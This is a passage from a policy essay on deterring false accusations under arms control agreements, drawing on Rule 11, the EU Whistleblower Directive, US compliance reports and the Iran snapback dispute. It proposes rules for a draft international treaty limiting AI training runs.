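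The rule changed again in 1993. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the amendments made penalties discretionary, limited their purpose to deterrence, and exempted anyone who withdrew a challenged document. The party seeking a penalty must first send its request to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it with the court.

The milder rule does not seem to have brought a flood of baseless lawsuits. The Federal Judicial Center later surveyed a national sample of district judges. In cases where the plaintiff had a lawyer, about 85 percent of the judges saw groundless lawsuits as no more than a small problem, and only 7 percent said the problem had grown during their time on the bench, according to the blog post *District Judges Surveyed re Rule 11* (2005). The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Facts About "LARA"* reports that 91 percent opposed a return to mandatory penalties and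 86 percent supported the 21-day period. In the earlier survey, 80 percent had wanted to keep the mandatory version. The questions differed, and many of the judges were different, but experience with the milder rule may well have persuaded some judges to prefer it.

### Judges and governments

A treaty council, like a court, has to discourage baseless claims before it knows which ones are baseless, but it would probably make more mistakes than a court. Even independent judges applied Rule 11 very differently. One in Arizona imposed no penalties, while another imposed them in 57 percent of rulings. Council members would have allies and rivals among the states they judged, and they would find it harder than a court to obtain internal documents or collect a fine.

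An unfair penalty would also do more damage, because it would stand out much more among a few treaty disputes than among thousands of lawsuits. So the American evidence is a good reason to keep penalties discretionary and rare.

This evidence is a weaker guide to what would stop a dishonest government. In the 1991 study, 51 percent of judges rated prompt rulings on motions to dismiss as very effective at controlling groundless lawsuits, compared with 23 percent for Rule 11 penalties. A prompt dismissal frustrates someone who wants money or a court order, but it might not matter to a government that wanted publicity and already had it.

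### Insiders who report violations

Employees who report a secret training run take a greater personal risk than governments do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn through their work of breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and nuclear safety. They are protected even if they make an honest mistake, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe, at the time they report, that their information is true. According to the directive's preamble, a reasonable suspicion is enough but an unsubstantiated rumour is not, and the person's motives should be irrelevant.

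MIRI's draft treaty, in the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, protects people who provide "credible information" in "good faith" but defines neither term. A government could argue that an engineer who was angry with her manager lacked good faith, even if her report was true. The EU Whistleblower Directive would protect her better because it requires reasonable grounds to believe the report was true, regardless of motive.

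In other respects the draft offers more. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, forbids prosecution, covers relatives and close associates, and makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the treaty. Members must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection and help them travel safely. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it might not help an official at a military data centre. The draft covers public officials, but many governments would refuse to let their officials hand military secrets to an international body. They might agree to let officials take classified evidence only to a small office within the technical body, staffed by people both sides had vetted.

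Offering asylum can also encourage people to invent stories. Curveball, the defector who made up the story that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, had been an asylum seeker in Germany. Members should therefore base protection on the danger a person faces, not on how useful their story is.

The directive requires EU countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide compensation for the resulting damage. Its preamble adds that the penalties should be proportionate, so that they do not deter honest people from reporting. The draft's article on whistleblowers has no such penalty and should add one, also limited to people who know that what they report is false. However, a penalty would rarely reach an anonymous foreign agent. If investigators trace a planted tip to a government, the council should treat the tip as that government's own accusation.

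The directive also helps whistleblowers prove retaliation. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, the employer has to prove that it had another, justified reason. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to governments. If a small country accused a large one and soon lost access to its market for AI chips, the large country would have to prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to the accusation.

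Scher and colleagues' version of the draft would let the United States and China interview AI researchers, but the researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Few people would reveal a secret government project with an official of that government in the room. It would be safer to record the interviews and have the technical body keep the recordings sealed unless someone alleged misconduct.

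### Private questions and penalty-free withdrawal

States also need an easy way to raise doubts. The directive encourages workers to report to their employer first if the employer can deal with the problem and there is no risk of retaliation. Workers can also go straight to a public authority. If they go to the public instead, they normally keep their protection only if earlier reports brought no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They don't have to wait if there is an imminent danger or if someone might destroy the evidence.

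An AI agreement could give states similar choices, with much shorter deadlines. A government would face no penalty for asking a question privately, however weak its grounds, but it would lose that protection if it went straight to the press without good reason to fear that the accused would hide the evidence. The technical body could also pass on questions without naming the government that asked, or add a suspicious site to its routine checks. A rival might use questions to seek commercial secrets, so the technical body should be able to refuse those that do not concern compliance and limit how many each state may ask.

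A government that had already made a formal charge would be protected if it withdrew the charge. One complaint about the 1983 version of Rule 11 was that it gave people little reason to drop a claim once they realised it was wrong, and perhaps a reason not to. Under an AI agreement, the accused could send its logs to the accuser and ask it to withdraw the charge within ten days. An accuser that withdrew in time would pay nothing.

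The accuser's response would also help reveal bad faith. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all disproved charges are honest mistakes and half are deliberate falsehoods. If 80 percent of the honest accusers and 20 percent of the dishonest ones withdraw after seeing the logs, four out of five of those who persist are dishonest. Persisting is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it is not enough for a penalty, because an honest accuser may suspect that the logs are fake.

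A dishonest government could still make a charge, benefit from the publicity and withdraw before any penalty applies. Penalty-free withdrawal should therefore end once inspectors enter the site, since by then the accuser may have got what it wanted. An accuser that made its charge in public should have to retract it in public. It should also need new evidence to make the charge again, much as the directive allows authorities to close repeat reports that add nothing new.

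## Accusations in national compliance reports

A government can escape penalties for abusive accusations by making them outside the treaty's procedures, for example at a press conference, in a joint statement with other governments, or in its own list of states it says break their agreements.

The United States complained about a Chinese missile test in a joint statement in August 2026. A State Department official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the countries China had warned received "only two hours' notice at best", according to Bloomberg's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China said it had notified the United States and others in advance. Its foreign ministry called the joint statement purely political and urged the countries behind it to stop abusing arms control bodies, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to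 stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). A time-stamped copy of China's notice would have shown how much warning other states had, but neither side had to produce one.

The United States also makes accusations of this kind every year, in a report to Congress.

### Who writes the American report

Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress a report by 15 April each year on how well the United States and other countries have kept their arms control commitments. The secretary of state prepares the report and must consult the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but needs agreement only from the director of national intelligence.

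Until 1999 the head of a separate arms control agency prepared the U.S. compliance report, and the intelligence chief was only consulted. Congress then assigned the drafting to the State Department, which conducts foreign policy and may have diplomatic reasons to pursue or drop an accusation. But it also gave the intelligence chief, whose agencies supply most of the facts, a veto over the conclusions.

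The law sets no procedure for settling disagreements between agencies. If the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. A director who refused to agree to the State Department's draft could therefore delay it and then report alone. This gives directors leverage, although the president can dismiss them.

The State Department bureau that led this work in early 2025 merged with the nonproliferation bureau that July to form a new one, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. Christopher Yeaw, who presented the seismic evidence against China in February 2026, heads the new bureau, which also works towards a new nuclear arms agreement and promotes exports of American nuclear technology. If the bureau still drafts the report, the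 same officials judge other countries' compliance, argue the American case in public and negotiate with the countries they accuse, which makes the intelligence director's veto more important.

### Violations, concerns and missing information

The most recent public edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* appears to be the 2025 report, which covers 2024. It uses "violation" when the United States has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, and "compliance concern" when the government has reason to believe a state may have done so but is unsure of the facts or the law. In practice, the report's wording has more than these two levels.

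| Conclusion | Example in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Violation | North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme |
| Compliance concern | Chinese military medical institutions study toxins with possible uses in weapons |
| Not enough information | Whether China eliminated an earlier biological weapons programme |
| Evidence does not support a violation, but concern remains | Myanmar has not been open about its past nuclear work |

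The State Department calls these conclusions findings, but this report counts them as accusations because the other parties to the agreements never authorised the department to judge their compliance.

When a compliance report puts doubts about facts and doubts about law in the same category, a concern is hard to answer. Under an AI agreement, a government might be unsure how many operations a training run used, or know the number but be unsure whether repeated operations count. The accused could answer the first doubt with its logs, but the second would need a ruling on what the rules mean.

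The accusation in the third row of the table puts China in a difficult position. The United States believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and complains that no information shows China destroyed what remained of it. China has never declared such a programme, which is an important omission if the American assessment is right. But if the assessment is wrong, China can't resolve the complaint by proving destruction, because it had nothing to destroy.

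Secret annexes hold some of the conclusions and evidence. The public edition lists no new issues about nuclear testing, yet ten months later the United States accused China of conducting a test in 2020. Outside readers cannot tell whether the evidence was in an annex or analysts found it later.

### Reagan's report and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The annual reports grew out of a dispute with the Soviet Union. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report that accused the Soviet government of violating, or probably violating, its commitments on seven matters. The following year Congress required annual reports on Soviet compliance.

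One of the seven concerned a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. A big radar deep inside a country could help guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Reagan's report called it "almost certainly" a violation. The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

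The Soviet Union answered the report within days with its own accusations. It complained about new American missiles in Western Europe, American radars, and covers that had hidden missile silos from Soviet satellites. Later it argued that the modernised American radars in Greenland and England violated the ABM Treaty, while the United States said it was allowed to upgrade existing radars.

Critics had reason to suspect political motives on the American side too. Reagan had announced a missile defence programme in 1983 that the ABM Treaty could restrict, and several of his officials distrusted arms control in general. But anyone with a satellite image could see where the radar was and which way it faced, and it closely resembled a Soviet radar already known to be for early warning. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished site, and in October 1989 Foreign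 Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

His admission confirmed the legal charge, but not the suggestion by some American officials that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence. It was more likely meant for early warning, and Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost more.

### Yellow rain

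Another charge in Reagan's report is still in dispute. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos described a yellow substance falling from aircraft and making people ill, and an American laboratory reported fungal toxins in a few samples.

Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate. Bee droppings explain the spots well, but not every refugee's story or every laboratory result. Most outside scientists who have examined the case doubt the charge, though the United States has never formally withdrawn it.

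The same part of Reagan's report correctly accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A reader who dismissed the whole item because of the evidence about bees would have missed one of the most serious treaty violations of the Cold War. But Yeltsin's admission is not evidence of toxin attacks in Laos. Accusers should list such charges separately and give each its own level of confidence, even if they concern the same treaty.

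### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet missiles launched from land with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013, American officials privately raised concerns with Russia about a cruise missile. The United States announced in its July 2014 compliance report that Russia was in violation, but did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Until then, Russia said it did not know which missile the United States meant. It then acknowledged the missile but said its range was below 500 kilometres.

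In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained more fully that Russia had tested the missile to well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. By combining the two kinds of test, he said, Russia had developed a banned missile that it could fire from a lorry. NATO governments supported the American conclusion, but the underlying intelligence remained secret.

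Russia showed the missile's launcher and container to foreign officers and journalists in January 2019. The United States and its main allies did not attend, reasonably objecting that nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its container. The treaty no longer provided a better test because its inspections had ended in 2001.

Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017) describes Russia's angry reply to that year's compliance report. The reply accused the United States of "creating dangerous conditions" for a nuclear arms race. Russia's most substantial complaint under the treaty was that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States said the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile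 from a launcher of the same family. Russia said the test proved its accusation, while the Pentagon said the launchers in Romania were configured differently.

The American complaint was stronger because it rested on reported tests of a prohibited combination, while the Russian one concerned what a launcher might be able to do. But each government needed details that the other kept secret, and reciprocal technical visits would have tested both charges better than further speeches.

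Every accusation should say what steps would give confidence that the accused state had returned to compliance. According to the U.S. Code, Congress passed a law in 2014 that required the president to assess what those steps, including verification, would be for Russia. Naming the steps gives the accused state less excuse for doing nothing and makes it harder for the accuser to change its conditions later.

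### The dispute of 2019

U.S. officials have also disagreed among themselves about the report. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), posted that April, was only about a dozen pages long, and the department soon temporarily took it down. Press reports said that intelligence officials and some State Department staff thought its assessment of Iran was slanted, at a time when the administration was increasing pressure on that country.

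A fuller version followed on 22 August. It gave more background on the Russian missile, according to *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019). The INF Treaty had ended 20 days earlier, so this material came too late for any debate about leaving it.

The episode suggests that intelligence agencies provide a useful check, but one that is hard for outsiders to see. The public learned about the disagreement from anonymous officials, not from the report. American intelligence estimates sometimes record dissent. The 2002 estimate on Iraq included the State Department's doubts that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, though the public could read them only after the invasion. A compliance report could likewise state which agency disagreed with a conclusion, and why, without revealing sources.

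Changes are easier to spot in a report with a regular format than in a series of speeches. On the day the fuller version appeared, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, published *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) and filed it with its fact sheets on Iran.

### Russian and Chinese objections

Russia has complained for years that the United States judges other countries' compliance but not its own. In 2013 its foreign ministry spoke of a "persistent unwillingness to look in the mirror", according to Interfax's *Moscow reacts to U.S. State Dept report on arms control* (2013). In 2020 the ministry pointed out that the section on the United States was the shortest in the U.S. compliance report and left out the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States had abandoned (statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Commentary by the Information and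 Press Department* (2020)).

The American section of the 2025 edition takes up about four of 51 pages, more than the sections on missiles and chemical weapons, but its length is a poor measure of its fairness. Its content gives better support to the Russian complaint. The U.S. State Department writes that when other countries formally raise a legitimate concern, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". A review with that purpose is unlikely to find a violation. The verdict for 2024 was full compliance with every obligation, the same verdict that *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball) reported for 2019.

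The law requires questions about other countries to reappear every year until they are resolved, but the United States has to list questions about its own conduct only if they were raised during the preceding year. In May 2021 Russia accused it of exceeding the New START limits by 101 missile launchers and bombers, according to RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*. The United States had converted these weapons to take them out of the count, but Russia did not accept that the conversions were irreversible. The 2025 edition repeats concerns about Chinese biological research that go back to 1993, but its assessment of American compliance with New START does not mention Russia's complaint. The complaint may have been weak, but American readers would need to know about it to judge.

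China has generally denied the accusations and complained about the motives behind them, as it did over the missile test in August 2026. Those answers do little to clear it, but some American experts also object that the evidence is thin. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made this criticism in 2020, when the US administration was itself withdrawing from arms control agreements.

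### When no international body can speak

Despite these faults, some true accusations might never have been made effectively without national reports. The ABM and INF treaties had joint commissions where the two sides could discuss complaints, but neither commission could rule against a side that disagreed. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the test ban treaty has no functioning council. If governments had waited for an agreed finding on the Krasnoyarsk radar, they would have had to wait until Shevardnadze admitted the violation in 1989.

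A written report can also be more restrained than a speech. Officials have to decide how certain to sound, identify the exact treaty provision and get another agency to approve the text. Other governments can reread the text a year later. These advantages depend on the drafters having some independence, and they mostly help large powers, because a country without satellites or a big intelligence service can seldom produce a comparable report on its accuser.

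### Two verdicts from the same data

MIRI's draft AI agreement would create good conditions for national reports. As Scher and colleagues explain, it supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, and both governments would have the technical body's full data to work from. The two governments would probably publish their own conclusions whenever the two-member council deadlocked.

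Shared data would make some of these disagreements easier to resolve than the one over the 9M729. In the earlier example, a Chinese operator uses 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares a run of 0.90 × 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese analysts have the same logs but assume different levels of utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours the declared run needs | Unexplained chip-hours | Largest hidden run |
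|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 720,000 | 0 | None |
| 40% | 630,000 | 90,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 45% | 560,000 | 160,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 50% | 504,000 | 216,000 | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

An American report could list 30 percent of the site's computing as unexplained while a Chinese report listed all of it as explained, and both would be correct under their own assumptions. If each report had to state its assumption, other governments would see that the dispute was about utilisation, which inspectors can measure, and that even the largest hidden run in the table falls short of the 10^24 limit on new models. The United States could still raise a concern about unapproved training, or about further training of an existing model, which has a lower limit, but it could not honestly claim that the gap showed a hidden new run above 10^24.

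If the United States relied on secret intelligence, such as an informant's account, as well as the shared logs, China could not reproduce its conclusion. Each report should therefore distinguish findings based only on shared data from findings that depend on national sources. Readers could then accept the first kind and suspend judgment on the second.

Other members would be worse off. If the United States accused India, it would have data from Indian sites, American intelligence and possibly the results of other countries' inspections, while India would have little more than its own records. The technical body should give an accused state all the shared data the accuser used against it, except whistleblowers' identities and other countries' secrets. The two powers might also agree to keep quiet about each other's violations. The technical body could make such a bargain harder to hide by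 publishing basic figures for every member, such as the number of unexplained discrepancies and how long they had been open.

### Rules for national accusations

No agreement could stop a government from publishing its suspicions, and a ban would be undesirable because it would silence honest accusers whenever the council was blocked. But members could accept four duties that apply whenever one of them publicly accuses another of a violation.

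The accuser should first notify the accused privately. The United States tries to raise concerns through diplomacy "whenever possible", but the 2025 edition of its compliance report describes concerns about Iran's biological research and acknowledges that the two governments did not discuss them that year. Thirty days' notice would be reasonable for a charge in an annual report. A warning could lead a guilty state to destroy evidence, but under MIRI's draft agreement this risk is smaller for data that Washington and Beijing have already received, because the accused cannot delete their copies. For a suspected hidden site, the accuser could notify the technical body first and the accused once inspectors were ready. If a dangerous run was under way, the accuser could go public at once.

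A state that accuses another in its compliance report should publish the rule it says was broken, the place and period of the alleged breach, and its calculations with their margin of error. If any evidence must stay secret, the state should say so and disclose whether anyone outside its government has examined that evidence.

A compliance report should print the accused state's reply next to the charge. The American government takes information from the accused country into account, but the introduction to its report doesn't commit it to printing the country's reply. An accused state could abuse a right to have its reply printed by submitting thousands of pages, so the reply should be no longer than the charge, with any supporting documents published separately. The accuser should respond to specific evidence in the reply, not just repeat its own conclusion.

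Governments would resist the duty to correct errors more than any other. In the 1980s American intelligence changed how it estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests, and the estimates fell. Yet the administration kept its charge that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. An AI agreement should require governments to reassess old charges whenever the members adopt a better method, and to announce the result as prominently as they announced the charge.

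Repeated accusations need a similar rule. When an accusation appears every year, readers may assume that new evidence supports it each time, even if the accuser has learned nothing since the first year. Each edition should give the date of the newest evidence and any change in the level of confidence. After, say, three years without new evidence, the accuser could either ask the technical body to review the case or move it to a list of inactive concerns. It could reopen the case if new evidence emerged, as sometimes happens when archives open or a government changes.

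## Consequences without an agreed finding

A national compliance report can embarrass the accused state, but it does not impose a penalty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave accusers much more power. If one government in the deal formally complained to the UN Security Council, the Council's old sanctions on Iran returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This mechanism, known as snapback, did not require anyone to find that Iran had broken the deal.

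Iran made the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb.

### From complaint to sanctions

The deal is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which set up snapback. A complaint could go through four steps.

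| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants, tries to resolve the issue | 15 days, or longer by consensus |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days, or longer for the ministers by consensus |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The Security Council votes | 30 days |

Without extensions, the whole process took at most 65 days. Each side appointed one member of the three-member advisory board, and the third was independent. Either side could ask for the board's opinion, which was not binding. If the accuser was still dissatisfied, it decided for itself whether the problem amounted to "significant non-performance". If it decided that it did, it could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

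The resolution required the Council to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Like any substantive resolution, the draft needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Although a veto normally protects the accused, the United States could use it here to bring back the sanctions after making a complaint, even if the other 14 members were all satisfied with Iran's conduct. Germany has no veto, so to bring back the sanctions after a complaint of its own, it would have needed a permanent member to veto the draft or at least seven members not to vote for it.

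This rule stopped Russia or China from shielding Iran, but the deal had few safeguards against abusive complaints. An accuser had to describe the good-faith efforts it had already made to settle the dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* presents this requirement as a way to limit abuse, but the deal did not say who would judge those efforts and set no penalty for complaints made in bad faith.

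The main deterrent was the likely loss of the deal. Iran had said that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. This would make an accuser hesitate to complain about a small breach, unless it wanted to destroy the deal.

The procedure was also lopsided. Iran could complain too, and did so in July 2020, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's article *Iran triggers dispute resolution mechanism under JCPOA* (2020). But the resolution's only automatic consequence was the return of sanctions on Iran, so Iran had no reason to take a complaint to the Security Council, and its real remedy was to stop complying.

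### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, gave up its seat on the Joint Commission. It still invoked snapback in August 2020, soon after the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran.

The US ambassador to the UN set out the legal case in an annex to Craft (2020), *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. Resolution 2231 lets any "JCPOA participant State" start the process, and an earlier paragraph names the United States as a participant. The drafters had added the word "State" to exclude the European Union, so they had evidently considered whom to leave out, yet they did not limit the right to current participants. The annex also argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it broke no law and could not change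 the text of a Council resolution.

Most other Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The president himself had referred to ceasing American participation in his 2018 order. The paragraph that lists the participants also encourages them to settle disputes through the deal's procedures, which the United States could no longer use.

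Craft's reading of the text was more plausible than its lack of support suggests, but it would have let a government enforce a deal whose limits it no longer accepted for itself. The American complaint also shows that an accusation can be true whatever its motive, since Iran was exceeding the deal's limits by then.

The Council's president took no action on the complaint, and the Council never voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments carried on as before. The Council's facilitator for Resolution 2231 continued to report on how states were implementing it. *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Kridelka, 2020) covers the period up to 17 December. The next American administration withdrew the claim in early 2021.

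### The European complaint of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and they had strong evidence that Iran was exceeding its limits. According to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal in February 2021. It had enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted 202.8 kilograms. It also had more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than the deal allowed.

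Iran argued that it was entitled to respond to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits. The deal let a dissatisfied participant stop complying, but according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, the participant had to go through the formal process first. Inspectors' measurements of Iran's uranium could not settle this legal question.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, under which it must account for its nuclear material. The board had the authority to make that finding, but not to decide whether Iran had also broken the 2015 deal, which was a separate agreement.

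Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The three European governments offered to postpone snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The first two conditions were about verification, but Iran had not promised such talks in the deal, so the threat of sanctions also served as a bargaining tool.

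On 28 August the three governments notified the Security Council. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have allowed six more months for diplomacy. Neither draft won the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to block them. The sanctions returned on 27 September, and the UN's Secretariat notified member states.

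### Three objections

Iran and Russia argued that Britain, France and Germany could not punish Iran for failing to perform because they had broken the deal themselves. The three governments had kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023, which they defended as a response to Iran's breaches. Russia said their use of snapback would contradict "fundamental principles of international law". There is some support for such a principle in the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which said that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. But the three governments had not left the deal, and Resolution 2231 does not require an accuser to have kept every commitment.

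The second objection concerned the earlier steps. In a letter of 11 August, circulated by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that the process had to begin with a referral under the deal's own procedure. The European governments answered that they had made one on 14 January 2020. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the discussions indefinitely on 4 February that year. Russia replied that the Joint Commission had never agreed to start the procedure, but this reply is weak because the deal let any participant refer a dispute without the others' consent. Iran argued more convincingly that nobody had completed the procedure, although Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use it.

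This dispute mattered because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. If the European governments had started the whole procedure again on 28 August and used the full 65 days, the sanctions could not have returned until 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. To finish in time, they would have had to start by 14 August. A deadline like this gives the accused a reason to stall and the accuser a reason to complain before it loses the right to.

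The third objection, that the resolution had expired, depended on the first two. Iran, Russia and China wrote on 18 October that all its provisions had ended. But under its own terms, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned. So if the European complaint was valid, the sanctions are still in force, and if it was invalid, they ended when the resolution expired.

The European governments have the better case under the text, but nobody had clear authority to rule on it, and two permanent members of the Security Council still reject it.

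### Restored on paper

In September 2026 Britain's UN ambassador said the UN sanctions on Iran "remain fully in force, binding on each and every UN member state", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain and the European Union had restored their own sanctions a year earlier. Russia and China say the UN sanctions don't exist, so they see no duty to enforce them.

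Russia and China have also kept the UN from checking whether other countries comply with the sanctions on Iran. The sanctions committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work. In April, Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its expert panel. On 17 September, 11 Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Siasat, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

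Snapback could restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but the monitoring still depended on ordinary votes and appointments. This is another reason for an AI agreement to renew its technical panel's mandate and budget automatically.

Without a working panel, it is hard to know how well governments apply the sanctions. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade them, and the United States says the panel would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners. UN experts have tested neither claim. France said it would study ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish useful evidence, but Iran and its partners would probably dismiss it as a group of accusers.

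The disagreement also affects newer cases. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. China and Russia opposed even putting the matter on the Council's agenda, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. The three European governments now had a second finding from the IAEA's board, but the argument about snapback continued.

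### What to settle in advance

An AI agreement with automatic consequences would need to answer four questions that the Iran deal left open.

| Question | United States, 2020 | Britain, France and Germany, 2025 | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | A state that had left | States still in the deal | Only states bound by the same limits |
| Must earlier steps come first? | It could no longer use them | They began in 2020, but nobody completed them | Yes, with a final date that no one can extend alone |
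| Does the accuser's own breach matter? | It said it had broken no law | They said Iran had broken the deal first | Hear both complaints separately |
| Who decides whether the complaint is valid? | Nobody with clear authority | Nobody with clear authority | Arbitrators chosen in advance |

Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI lets any party raise a concern. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remains a party during that time, so it could announce its departure and still accuse others for a year. A departing state should keep the right to ask questions and request inspections, because its suspicions might be correct, but it should lose the right to trigger an automatic penalty.

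Under the draft agreement, other states could still use force against the AI projects of a state that has left, but that state could no longer use the dispute procedure to complain about an unjustified attack. The draft should let former members use the procedure in such cases.

Compulsory earlier steps protect an innocent state by giving it a chance to explain itself, but a guilty state can use them to delay. The agreement should let the accuser proceed when the time for these steps runs out, even if the accused boycotted the meetings. An extension should require both sides' consent and have a fixed end date. Because the 2020 extension was indefinite, participants could still argue five years later about whether the first step had finished.

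If an accuser's own breach barred its complaint, two states that were both cheating could not effectively accuse each other. For example, if the United States secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then discovered a Chinese run of the same size, barring the American complaint would protect both runs from scrutiny. It would be better to investigate both and apply the same consequences to each. A state in serious breach should not gain from its rival's punishment, for example by being allowed to expand its own computing.

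Whether a complaint took effect depended on what officials did. In 2020 the Council's president did not put a draft to the vote, and the complaint had no effect. In 2025 the president put a draft to the vote, and the Secretariat later notified governments that the sanctions were back in force. The accused state and its allies could then say that officials had exceeded their powers.

An AI agreement could let three arbitrators decide within five days whether the accuser was entitled to complain and had completed the earlier steps. They would not judge whether the accusation was true. If they missed the deadline, the process should continue, because otherwise the accused could benefit from obstructing them.

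Automatic consequences should also be measures that a council can reverse, such as sanctions or a data centre shutdown, rather than bombing. The council can match these measures to the strength of the evidence.

### Force on "credible evidence"

MIRI's draft nonetheless allows force without an agreed finding. Its article on protective actions lets a state sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a data centre if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The state need not wait for a decision by the two-member executive council.

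Scher and colleagues' safeguards require the action to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or resources, or wider military aims. It must also publish a statement of its targets and when it will stop.

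They argue that an agreement should state the limits on force openly, because a state that feels threatened may use force whatever the agreement says. They also think a credible threat of force would deter cheating. The first argument is reasonable, since an agreement that did not mention force would not prevent it. But permitting force can make an attack easier to justify, especially when the conditions are vague.

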